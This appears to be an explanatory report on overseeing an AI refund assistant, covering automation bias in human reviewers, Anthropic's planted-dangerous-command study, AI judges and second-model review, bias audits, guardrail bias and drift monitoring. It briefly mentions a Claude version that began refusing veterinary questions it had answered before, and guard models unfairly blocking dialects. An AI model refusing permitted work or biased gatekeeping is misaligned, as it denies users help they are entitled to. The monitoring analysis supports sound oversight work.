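Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asks its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. Users approve 97% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The newsletter Resilient Cyber quotes an earlier figure of 93%. About 62% of users have switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

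A 97% approval rate doesn't prove that users are careless, because a careful reviewer would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were harmless. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they do object to larger and rarer decisions, though they may reject a plan just because they wanted something else. Finding out whether users read the requests requires knowing which ones are dangerous.

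Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 paid testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command appeared in place of an ordinary permission request. Approving it did no damage, because only the text on the screen had changed. The testers knew that they were taking part in an evaluation, but not which behaviour it measured. Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode, an AI check that now replaces most of the requests. Its published counts imply this breakdown:

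| | Auto mode blocked | Auto mode allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands, and auto mode caught 89%. The testers caught six (5%) of the 116 commands that auto mode missed and 15% of those it caught, so the commands it missed were probably harder for people too. If the retailer's staff also caught 5% of the wrong replies that the guard model missed, reading all 97,120 replies that it passes would cost about $48,600 a month and catch five wrong ones.

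The retailer's staff would probably do better than that. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, and each saw only one dangerous command. Anthropic also has an interest in the result. Its announcement doesn't give the share of harmless commands that auto mode blocked in the study, which matters because a check that blocked every command would catch all the dangerous ones.

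Evidence from real use supports the same conclusion but is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

Violations are also far more common in the retailer's queue, where about 31% of the flagged replies break a rule. Managers can therefore treat a very high approval rate as a warning sign, because a reviewer who approves 97% of flagged replies unchanged can be catching at most 86 of the 900 violations.

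### Effort, expertise and disagreement

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data using suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. Many review screens add that effort by letting people approve with one click but asking for a written reason when they reject. The retailer could ask for the same thing for both decisions, such as the number of the rule that applied.

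Experts seem less prone to automation bias. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of it and four without. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs and gave them unfamiliar tasks, such as predicting whether a criminal would reoffend. The evidence was much weaker when experts did a task from their own work, as they did in all four studies that found no bias.

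The survey suggests that the online workers had no incentive to review the recommendations properly, since they earn more by finishing quickly. The experts in these studies usually had more knowledge and more reason to care, so it's hard to tell which helped. The retailer can get reviewers with both by using refunds staff who also handle the complaints that follow a bad decision.

Careful reviewers can still disagree. In *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (2026), two people independently judged 60 test cases from an application built on a language model, without seeing the automatic verdicts. They agreed on 50 of them, or 83.3%. But two people who both pass most cases will often agree by chance, and Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

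κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ),

where *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ the agreement expected by chance. The paper reports a kappa of 0.359, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about 74% of the cases. One of the two reviewers agreed with the application's automatic release check no more often than chance. Some apparent misses are therefore disagreements about what the rule means, and a clearer rule with more borderline examples would do more about those than telling reviewers to concentrate.

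### When people and AI do worse together

On average, a person and an AI model working together do worse than the better of the two working alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The combination did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone.

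Whether combining people with AI improved performance depended heavily on which was better alone. When people were better, the combination outperformed them by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, adding a person made performance 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI's alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55%, and the two together 69%. With the same set-up and an equally accurate AI, people identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own judgement.

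Results also depended on the type of task. Human-AI combinations showed an average loss when people chose between fixed options and an average gain when they created something, such as a text or an image, though the gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Approving or rejecting a reply is a choice between fixed options, while rewriting one is closer to creation, which is another reason to let the retailer's reviewers edit drafts. Showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence made no significant difference, so the guard model's stated reason may save reviewers time without improving their decisions.

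Most of these experiments predate the wide use of chatbots, and in more than 95% of the systems a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input. The experiments also usually scored overall performance, whereas the retailer loses far more from a released violation than from a blocked reply. Still, the retailer would be sensible to let its software count the days and use people where they know more, for example when a customer describes a fault that the rules don't mention.

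### How Deloitte's reviewers missed wrong references

In December 2024, Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations hired the consultancy Deloitte to review the computer system behind its Targeted Compliance Framework, which enforces the obligations of people on benefits. Deloitte's final report was dated 4 July 2025. In August, a welfare academic told a journalist that the report contained a significant number of errors, according to correspondence the department released. The journalist then asked Deloitte about four academic works it had apparently cited wrongly.

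In a letter to Australia's finance department, Deloitte (2025) said its team had used generative AI for two publishing tasks at the end of the project: shortening a court case summary, and completing and formatting the citations. For the citations, staff gave the tools a full source list, the draft citations and a style guide. All team members had received training that covered the importance of checking every output against source materials. Staff reviewed the AI's output before using it and corrected some errors but missed others.

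Six weeks later, Deloitte's chief executive, Joanne Gorton, apologised and accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed on this occasion". Deloitte didn't explain in either letter who had done the review or whether anyone had looked up the references.

The reviewers may have expected a formatting tool to change only punctuation and italics, in which case they had little reason to check whether a title was real. Simple code could have flagged any title in the finished citations that wasn't on the source list, provided the list was correct.

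The department demanded a full check of the references and a personal assurance that the new version would be verified. Deloitte found further errors and refunded just over A$97,000 of a contract originally worth about A$440,000, according to CFO Dive. The government published a corrected report in October 2025 and replaced it in February 2026 with a further corrected version (*Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review*), though the later corrections may have been unrelated to AI. Deloitte stood by its findings. A press report in the AI Incident Database quotes one critic, Rudge, who hesitated to call Deloitte's whole report illegitimate because other evidence supports its conclusions.

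### Must a person oversee each decision?

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that make high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, those people must be able to understand the system's limits, override its output, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

These duties don't apply yet. According to the law firm Cooley, the EU postponed them in an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, partly because the technical standards were late. They are now due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to a timeline from European Parliament Research. A refund assistant is probably not high-risk, but a system that screened the retailer's job applicants would be.

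Knowing about automation bias does little to protect reviewers from it. Deloitte had trained its team to check AI output, but the team still missed errors. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum for how many errors reviewers must catch, so a company might try to comply by providing a clear display and a stop button, even if its customers' staff approve almost every output.

Financial regulators have instead put overall accountability first, as Alexander reported. In June the Bank of England's deputy governor, Breeden (2026), said in *Agents of change* that relying on a person for all agent actions is unlikely to be realistic, and suggested that more sophisticated accountability frameworks may be needed. The Bank of England's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a similar debate among industry members. One member thought that errors may become hard to detect, and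 that firms may have to monitor a system's individual components in real time rather than its outputs.

The best argument for human oversight is that it can help the person affected. If an AI system wrongly rejects a loan application, an employee with the authority to override it can reverse the decision the same day, whereas fining the bank two years later doesn't get the applicant a loan. A legal duty to keep human reviewers also prevents a firm from removing them as soon as they cost more than the errors they prevent.

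On the other hand, a firm that is responsible for the overall result has to care about errors that no reviewer sees, and it can spend its money on whatever catches the most errors, which in Anthropic's test was software. A firm that only has to employ a reviewer may end up with someone to blame instead of a working check. But accountability depends on errors coming to light. Deloitte's errors came to light because an academic noticed them, while a customer who is wrongly refused a refund may never find out that the refusal was a mistake.

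The two positions are closer than they look, because Article 14 requires oversight in proportion to a system's risk and autonomy but doesn't generally require a person to approve each output. The exception is remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This rule has exemptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

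Singapore's draft guidelines for financial institutions were more practical. According to Lexplosion Solutions' *Navigating AI Risk Management In Financial Institutions In Singapore* (2026), they called for human oversight to account for automation bias and decision fatigue, and for firms to document interventions. Those records would at least show a firm how often its reviewers overrule the system.

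### Planting known errors

Records of interventions don't show what reviewers missed. The retailer can measure this by planting replies with known violations among the real ones, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands. Fifty planted replies a month would take reviewers two and a half hours to check and cost $75. If reviewers caught 35 of them, the retailer could be fairly confident that the true catch rate was between 56% and 81%. The planted violations should resemble real ones the assistant has made, and the software must stop planted replies from reaching customers even when a reviewer approves them.

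The monthly sample needs the same test. When the error rate is at the retailer's limit, the threshold of three errors triggers an investigation in 88% of months if staff notice every error, but in only 68% if they notice 70% of them. Once the retailer knows what share of errors staff notice, it can adjust the count. At 70%, three errors found would suggest about four in the sample.

Anthropic's study shows that planted errors can measure attention. It didn't test whether people become more careful when they know some cases are planted, so the retailer would have to compare results before and after telling its staff.

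### Changing the order and the workload

Reviewers can't simply adopt the machine's verdict if they record their own before seeing it. The retailer could hide the guard model's score and reason until the reviewer has chosen. Being in the queue would still suggest a violation, because only flagged replies go there, so the retailer could also mix in some unflagged replies from the monthly sample. The blind reviewers in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* often disagreed with the automatic check, which shows that their verdicts were independent but not that they were more accurate. The retailer should test the change with planted errors before making it permanent, since it also slows reviewers down.

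There is better evidence for limiting how many cases each reviewer handles. Anthropic's testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while auto mode's rate stayed the same. The retailer's only reviewer handles 96 flagged replies a day, which two people could split. The retailer could also avoid many approvals by asking staff to approve a whole refund instead of each step the assistant takes. But even early in a session, testers missed about five in six dangerous commands, so reducing the workload won't be enough if reviewers don't take the task seriously.

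The same decline is a reason to rotate staff, though Anthropic didn't test whether a break or a change of task restores attention. Rotation can make review worse if it replaces experienced refunds staff with people who don't know the rules, so two employees who both know refunds could swap between the review queue and customer calls every couple of hours.

### A second person or a second model

Suppose one reviewer catches 70% of the 900 flagged violations and passes the other 270, along with the 1,980 good replies. A second reviewer needs to read only these 2,250, which costs $3,375 a month. If the second reviewer also catches 70%, and their errors are independent, the violations released fall from 270 to 81. In practice both will tend to miss the same difficult cases, and the second may trust the first's approval, so the software should hide the first reviewer's decision. Even so, if each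 released violation costs $500, the second review pays for itself by catching seven a month.

People and AI models may complement each other because they make different mistakes. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports that mixed groups of people and models were more accurate than either alone, in a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses for over 2,100 realistic written cases. Adding a single model to a group of people noticeably improved the result. This is more encouraging than the average that Vaccaro and colleagues found, possibly because the study combined several diagnoses instead of having one person accept or reject a machine's answer.

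Among the remedies here, a second AI has the strongest result for catching what people miss, since auto mode blocked 800 of the 910 dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers approved. However, *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false verdict from an earlier check can change an AI judge's decision even when the judge can inspect the evidence itself. Telling the judge to ignore earlier verdicts is only a partial fix, because it can also lose useful corrections. A second model may also share the first one's blind spots, especially if both come from the same maker. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

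The retailer could run a model from a different maker on the 2,250 replies that its first reviewer approved, without showing it any earlier verdict, and ask a second person to read only those it flags. If the model flagged half of the 270 violations and a quarter of the 1,980 good replies, the second person would read 630 replies, which would take about 32 hours and cost $945 a month. This could stop up to 135 violations.

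## How are bias and drift found when no single answer shows them?

Two customers ask the retailer's assistant for a refund on the same $80 kettle, and neither order record has a delivery date. The assistant asks one customer for the date and tells the other that it can't help. A reviewer who saw only one of these replies might well pass it. The bias shows only if someone notices that customers who write imperfect English usually get the second reply. Drift is just as hard to see. If the share of drafts that break a rule rises from 1% to 2%, 98 in 100 are still fine, and the bad ones look like errors the assistant has always made.

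### Paired testing

To test for bias, the retailer can send the assistant the same request twice, changing only the name, the dialect or another sign of the customer's group. If the outcomes differ consistently, that change must be the cause. Economists developed the method with invented job applications. In an experiment in Boston and Chicago, applications with White-sounding names got about 50% more calls from employers than those with Black-sounding names.

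Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, repeated the experiment with 14 language models in place of the employers. They wrote four pairs of applicants for each of 6,006 real US job postings, making 24,024 pairs. The applicants in each pair differed only in their names, and the model had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

A pair says something about bias only if the two applicants get different answers. GPT-3.5-turbo, released in 2023, accepted only the applicant with the White-sounding name in 953 pairs and only the other applicant in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is 2.12% of the total, so the gap is 2.12 percentage points. McNemar's test shows whether chance could explain such an imbalance:

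χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*),

where *b* and *c* are the numbers of pairs that favour each group. Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 less than 5% of the time, and here the value is 186.

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White-sounding names. Nine favoured Black-sounding names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, though two of these results could be due to chance, given how many models the team tested. Among OpenAI's models, the gap went from 2.12 points in favour of White-sounding names to 0.61 points in favour of Black-sounding names, and then to almost zero. A bias test therefore applies only to the model version tested.

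Suppose the retailer sends its assistant 1,000 pairs of refund requests, each with one in standard English and one in a dialect, and the outcomes differ in 30 pairs. In 22 of these only the standard English request succeeds, and in 8 only the dialect request does. McNemar's test gives a statistic of 5.6, so this imbalance is unlikely to be due to chance. Software can compare the outcomes, so staff have to read only the 30 pairs that differ.

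Some differences are noise, because a model may answer the same question differently when asked again. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites rates of 2.8% and 7.0% from an earlier study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The retailer can measure this noise by including some pairs of identical requests.

Noise matters most when an audit counts changes in both directions. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar, 2026) tested 18 models that grade contact-centre employees, using 3,000 real transcripts. Changing an irrelevant detail, such as the employee's name, reversed between 5.4% and 13.0% of the yes-or-no grades, though some of those reversals may be noise. The largest effect, up to 16.4%, came from telling the model about an employee's past performance, and instructions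 to be fair helped only a little. If the retailer uses a model to grade its staff, it should leave out their earlier scores.

### How a paired test can miss bias

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage to five recent models. The applications differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant gap after they corrected for the number of tests. Without this correction, 36 tests at the usual 5% level would produce about two false findings on average even if no bias existed.

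A test may find no disparity because it is too weak to detect one. Vohra and Ravikiran therefore added disparities of known size to the triage rankings. They measured a disparity of 0.50 as 0.48, but couldn't reliably tell one of 0.10 from zero. The retailer can do the same by programming a copy of its assistant to refuse 2% more of the requests in dialect, then checking whether its test finds the difference.

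Models may also recognise the test. The five models gave a tie every time they ranked identical applications under four different names. When asked later what the request was for, they described it as a test of bias or fairness in 89% of cases. They also gave a tie when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties aren't proof of a hidden preference, but such a test can't reveal one either. The retailer should send the two requests in separate conversations, mixed with ordinary requests.

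The choice of test cases also matters. *Auditing demographic bias in AI-based emergency police dispatch* (2026) examined 19,800 answers from 11 models about how urgently police should respond to a call. Bias appeared when the urgency was unclear and largely disappeared when the details made it clear. The retailer would therefore learn little from testing a refund request on day 5, because the assistant should approve it for anyone. Requests with missing delivery dates or disputed faults would make better tests.

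A bias test that uses names to signal a person's group also can't replace one that uses dialect. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which different signals of the same group changed models' responses in ways that only partly overlapped.

### Comparing outcomes between groups

Paired tests use requests that the retailer invents, which may differ from what real customers write about. The retailer can also compare real outcomes between groups. The simplest measure is demographic parity, which *Robust Decentralized Fairness Auditing* (2026) defines as the difference between the rates at which two groups receive a positive decision.

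US hiring guidelines, in force since 1978, use a ratio instead. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, federal agencies generally treat this as evidence of adverse impact. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, about 6.5% of applications with Black-sounding names and 9.7% of those with White-sounding names got a call. The ratio is 0.67, well below 0.8. If the rates had been 52.8% and 56%, the gap would have been the same 3.2 points, but the ratio would have been 0.94.

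The four-fifths ratio ignores sample size. If an employer hires 10 of 20 applicants from one group and 7 of 20 from another, the ratio is 0.7, but chance could easily explain the difference. The result also depends on which outcome the organisation counts. Suppose the assistant wrongly refuses 5% of valid requests in standard English and 7% of those in dialect. The approval rates are 95% and 93%, so the ratio is 0.98 and passes easily, even though the rate of wrong refusals is 40% higher for dialect. When a system approves most requests, comparing approval rates can hide large differences in wrong refusals that the retailer wants to find.

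To tell a rate of 5% from one of 7%, the retailer needs about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

cases in each group. The 1.96 limits the chance of a false finding to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. With *p*₁ = 0.05 and *p*₂ = 0.07, *n* is about 2,200. Reading 4,400 cases at a minute each costs $2,200. If only one valid request in ten is in dialect, the retailer also has to collect 22,000 of them to get enough.

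Measuring rare errors takes far larger samples. The retailer allows at most 0.25% of refusals to be wrongful. To distinguish a rate of 0.25% from one of 0.35%, it would need about 47,000 refusals per group, but the assistant issues only 10,000 a month in total. Paired testing is the practical choice at such low rates, because the retailer can create as many difficult requests as it likes.

A gap between groups may also come from differences in what they ask. If customers in one region tend to write later, the assistant will correctly refuse more of them. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that some groups' refusal rates looked inflated because those groups appeared more often in the harmful part of the test data. Similar differences can mislead even a careful audit. In one part of Vohra and Ravikiran's study, Black applicants seemed to score 0.32 points lower under a different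 wording, but the two groups had received different applications. On shared applications, the effect was 0.01. The retailer should at least compare requests with similar day counts.

The organisation probably doesn't record its customers' ethnicity, and guessing it from names would introduce errors. It can still compare answers across languages, regions and writing styles.

### When fairness measures conflict

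Suppose 1,000 customers in each of two regions ask for refunds, and 900 of the requests are valid in the first region but only 800 in the second. An assistant that made no errors would approve 90% of requests in the first region and 80% in the second, so its approval rates would differ even though its error rates were both zero. To equalise the approval rates, it would have to pay 100 refunds that the rules don't allow, refuse 100 that customers are owed, or do some of each.

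Measures based on errors can conflict as well. Suppose the guard model catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 2% of good replies in both regions, but 1% of drafts break a rule in one region and 3% in the other. About 31% of flags are correct in the first region and 58% in the second. The retailer could use different thresholds to make these percentages equal, but then the regions would differ in their rates of missed violations or false alarms. As long as the guard makes mistakes and the regions have different rates of violations, no thresholds can make all three measures equal across the regions.

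The retailer should mainly compare wrongful refusals, because its own rules determine which requests are valid. An employer screening job applicants has no such rules to show which decisions are correct, so it may have little to compare except selection rates.

A useless check can also produce equal rates. *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025) compared four commercial moderation services with a baseline that labelled comments at random, which was almost perfectly fair despite having no value as a check. Google's service came closest to the baseline in fairness, while OpenAI's had the largest gaps, especially between comments about different sexual orientations. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 changed how fair the services were, so the retailer should repeat its bias tests whenever it moves a threshold.

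### Bias in the guardrail itself

A fair assistant can still produce unfair results if the guard model blocks one group's messages more often. Classifiers have long had this problem. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) describes research from 2019 in which models were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English as offensive, a bias they had learned from the labels people gave to earlier tweets.

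Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters that screen requests to image generators. They had a language model rewrite each request in five English dialects and checked that the meaning stayed the same. The open-source filter NSFW-T wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English. Its false alarm rate hardly changed in Indian English and fell in Jamaican English. OpenAI's moderation service caught 30.0% of harmful requests in standard English but 4.6 percentage points fewer in Jamaican English.

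Random typos that changed the text by a similar amount had much less effect, so unfamiliar spelling alone didn't explain the false alarms. Retraining NSFW-T on equal numbers of examples from each dialect removed the gap. A retailer that rents its filters can't retrain them, but it can run the same kind of test before choosing a filter.

Emotion detectors need the same scrutiny. Many companies would like to use them to send angry customers to staff. According to *Reinforcing Stereotypes of Anger* (2025), the popular model SpanEmo wrongly detected anger in 25% of tweets in general American English and 60% of tweets in African American English. At the retailer, such a model could send calm customers to a slow queue because of how they write.

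Guard models may also flag text partly because of the groups it mentions. *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) found that Llama Guard 3 flagged 38.1% of web sentences mentioning transgender people and 21.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. Two annotators would have kept 91.3% of the guard-flagged text they read. But the comparison included only sentences that at least one older filter had already flagged, and the sentences about the two groups differed in content, which may explain part of the gap.

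Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, removed that difficulty by using 421 sentences in which only the group changed. Most of the apparent gaps in false alarms disappeared, but some gaps in misses remained. One model, Hy4 Preview, missed hateful statements about women 8.3 points more often than the same statements about other groups. In 22 of the 30 sentences where this happened, its explanations described the statement about women as personal dislike or an attack on one individual, but the same words about another group as an attack on that group. All four models in the test had balanced accuracy above 95%, so an overall score would not have revealed the problem.

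Wang and Song then added a definition of hate speech that listed sex as a protected characteristic. The gap for women remained, and one model missed more hateful statements about immigrants, whom the definition didn't mention. A retailer that adds "treat all customers equally" to its policy therefore still has to test whether the guard model does so.

### Five sources of drift

An organisation can pass all these tests in October and fail them in January. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the correct answer to the same input changes. If the retailer extends its refund window to 60 days, a refusal on day 40 turns from right to wrong although the assistant has stayed the same. The retailer's error rate can change for five reasons:

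| Source | Example | How to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Customers' requests | More people write after day 30 because they received presents early | Compare this month's requests with an earlier month's |
| The provider's model | The provider replaces the model or changes how it runs | Rerun a golden set |
| Source documents | Last year's refund policy returns to the files | Log document versions and ask questions with known answers |
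| The guard model | A new version gives the same replies lower scores | Rescore stored replies |
| Reviewers | Staff approve more as the work becomes routine | Plant known errors and have staff judge old cases again |

When the share of flagged replies doubles, either the assistant or the guard model may have changed. To find out which, the retailer can rerun the guard on replies it stored months ago. If the same replies now get different scores, the guard has changed, possibly because someone edited its instructions. *Who Drifted* (2026) simulates such an edit by telling the same judge to choose the lower of two scores whenever it is unsure.

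A new version of a guard or judge can make old thresholds useless. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) had two consecutive versions of Mistral-Small score the same research proposals. The newer version gave a single score to 93% of them, and 59% of the top group changed between versions. Newer judges aren't reliably stricter or better. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) compared five pairs of versions on student essays and found that the newer version agreed with human graders more in some pairs and less in others.

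### Evidence that hosted models change

In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025), Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues monitored 189 model services from ten providers for more than four months. Every hour they sent each service the letter "x" and recorded the probabilities it assigned to the first word or symbol of its answer. These probabilities vary slightly from one request to the next, so the team looked for shifts much larger than the usual variation. They identified 37 suspected changes, or nearly one per service per year. Almost all affected models that anyone can download, and the team found none in OpenAI's 19 services.

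This test would cost the retailer about 14 cents a year, but only 23% of the services the team could reach on a large marketplace return the probabilities the test needs. It also can't show whether a change matters. One of the 37 was probably a superficial change in how the service converts text into symbols. The retailer could respond to an alert by running a more expensive test.

Using a dated model version only partly protects against drift. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) retested one fixed version of Claude after seven weeks. The model no longer wrote any reasoning at the low-effort setting, and it refused two veterinary questions it had previously answered. One measure of bias roughly halved, while another stayed the same to three decimal places. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports an effect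 that was strong in eight runs of a dated GPT-4o model in May 2026 but absent in eight runs in June. The paper attributes the change to an unannounced update, but this is one small case and OpenAI hasn't confirmed the update.

In an often-cited older study, the share of GPT-4's code that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10% between March and June 2023. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) presents this as a change without a new version. Chauvin and colleagues point out that the study compared explicitly different versions, so it is better evidence about upgrades than about silent changes.

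Providers can also miss faults in their own systems. In August 2025, a routing error began sending some Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, according to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*. The error affected 0.8% of requests at first and 16% in the worst hour. Anthropic's evaluations didn't detect the problem, partly because the model often recovers from isolated mistakes. If the retailer had run 200 test cases when the fault began, only one or two would have gone to the wrong servers.

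Changing a product's instructions can have the same effect as changing its model. In April 2026 Anthropic told its coding agent to keep its final answers under 100 words. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* explains that several weeks of testing had shown no harm, but a broader set of tests later found a 3% drop in performance. The retailer should therefore test edits to the assistant's instructions as carefully as it would test a new model.

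Ordinary software monitoring won't detect such changes, because the system keeps answering and reports no errors. *Evaluation Blindness* (2026) recommends tracking the length of replies, their similarity to earlier ones and customer satisfaction. These signals are easy to collect, though a sudden drop in length may be harmless.

### Golden sets and shadow runs

The retailer already has a golden set of 200 replies for testing its guard model. To test the assistant, it needs a set of customers' requests with agreed outcomes, which it should rerun on a schedule as well as before each planned change. *RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of requests for which two versions choose different outcomes, such as answering, declining or passing the case to staff. A different outcome may be an improvement, so this measure only shows which cases someone should read. It also misses errors when the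 outcome stays the same, such as when both versions answer but one gives a 30-day window and the other a 60-day window.

The old version should first run twice on the same requests. If the two runs differ on 3% of them, about six of the 200 outcomes will change by chance. McNemar's test works here too. If the new version gets 12 requests wrong that the old one got right, and gets 3 right that the old one got wrong, the test statistic is 4.3, which is just enough to suggest that the new version is worse.

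Chishti and colleagues recommend separate limits for each kind of risk. In their example, a coding assistant must pass more than 95% of its tests on database code but meet the format rules every time. The retailer could tolerate a few clumsy answers about delivery but no failures on dangerous products. The team tried its approach on several Claude models with 25 prompts. Login and database code mostly stayed stable, but structured data often came out in the wrong format. The trial was small and manual, and the team chose its limits by intuition.

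Upgrades are worth testing even if the provider promises better results. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open chat models on tests of trustworthiness. Scores changed by 8 points on average, and nearly half of the 40 changes were for the worse.

A golden set contains only the requests that the people who wrote it thought of. In a shadow run, the retailer sends real requests to both the old and the new version but shows customers only the old version's replies. The retailer has to disconnect the new version from the payment software, or customers could get two refunds. If the two versions choose different outcomes for 100 of 2,000 requests, staff can read both replies to each of those 100 in a little over three hours.

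Only the first reply in each conversation gives a fair comparison, because the customer's next message responds to the old version. A shadow run also requires access to both versions, so it can't reveal an unannounced change after the provider has made it. The retailer needs stored results from its golden set to detect that kind of change.

### Changes in what customers ask

A golden set stays the same when customers change, so the retailer also has to compare the requests themselves. Suppose it sorts them by the number of days since delivery:

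| Days since delivery | October | January |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 14 | 50% | 35% |
| 15 to 30 | 30% | 30% |
| More than 30 | 20% | 35% |

*The Dice Roll Method* (2026) describes two standard tools for such comparisons. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between the two cumulative distributions. Here that gap is 15 points, because half of October's customers had written by day 14, compared with 35% in January. The Population Stability Index adds up the changes across categories:

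PSI = Σ (*q* − *p*) ln(*q*/*p*),

where *p* is a category's old share and *q* its new one. The result here is 0.14. By a common rule of thumb, a value below 0.1 is minor and one above 0.25 is large.

Neither number shows whether the assistant is making more mistakes. Suppose it breaks a rule in 0.5% of replies to requests made up to day 30 and in 3% of replies to later requests. The overall rate would rise from 1.0% in October to 1.4% in January, even though the rate for each kind of request stayed the same. The retailer should track the two kinds separately, or it may blame the provider for a rise caused by a change in what its customers request.

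### Control charts and clean samples

A control chart compares the error rate in each new sample with a limit that chance alone rarely exceeds. Suppose staff read a random 2,000 of the assistant's drafts each week, before the guard model acts on them, and 1% normally break a rule. The standard deviation of the weekly rate is

σ = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*) = √(0.01 × 0.99 / 2,000) = 0.22%.

The usual alarm threshold is three standard deviations above the normal error rate, or about 1.7%. In a sample of 2,000, that is 34 errors instead of the expected 20. Chance alone would trigger the alarm in roughly one week in 400, so when it goes off, the retailer has good reason to investigate and perhaps return to the previous version.

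If the error rate doubles to 2%, the chart has about an 85% chance of raising the alarm in the first week. If the rate rises only to 1.5%, the chance is about one in four each week, and the alarm takes four weeks on average. A cumulative chart can detect small increases sooner. Each week, the retailer could subtract 25 from the number of errors and add the result to a running total, never letting the total fall below zero, and raise the alarm when it reaches 12. Weeks with 29, 31 and 28 errors would bring the total to 4, 10 and 13, triggering the alarm in the third week, although no single week reached 34.

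Reading 2,000 drafts costs about $1,000 a week, so the retailer might read that many only for a month or two after a change. A control chart also can't show whether the normal rate is acceptable. An assistant that has always broken the rules in 5% of its drafts would stay within limits based on its own past rate.

To show that customers get no more than 1 wrong reply in 1,000, the retailer needs to check a sample of the replies it actually sends. If the true rate were exactly 0.1%, the chance of finding no errors in *n* replies would be 0.999ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *n* is about 3,000. After 3,000 replies without an error, the retailer can be 95% confident that the rate is below its limit. If staff find one error, they need about 4,700 replies for the same confidence, so the monthly sample of 5,000 can contain at most one error if it is to show that the limit is met.

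An assistant with half the permitted error rate would have only a 22% chance of passing this test by producing 3,000 replies in a row without an error. The retailer would also need a separate sample for each group it wants to protect. If customers who write in a particular dialect receive 2,000 replies a month, staff would have to read every one for six weeks, and find no errors, to give those customers the same assurance.

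## What should happen when a limit is crossed?

At the start of a month, the retailer's engineers edit the assistant's instructions to make its replies friendlier. By the end of the first week, staff have found three wrong replies in their sample, all promising refunds after day 30, which is enough to start an investigation. The retailer also has to decide what the assistant may do during the investigation and what the retailer owes the customers who got those promises.

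### An error budget

An error budget is the number of errors that a tolerance allows over a period. *Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) describes a service that must handle 99.9% of requests successfully. If it receives 1,000,000 requests in four weeks, 1,000 of them can fail. The retailer tolerates 1 wrong reply in 1,000, so with 100,000 replies a month, its budget is 100 errors.

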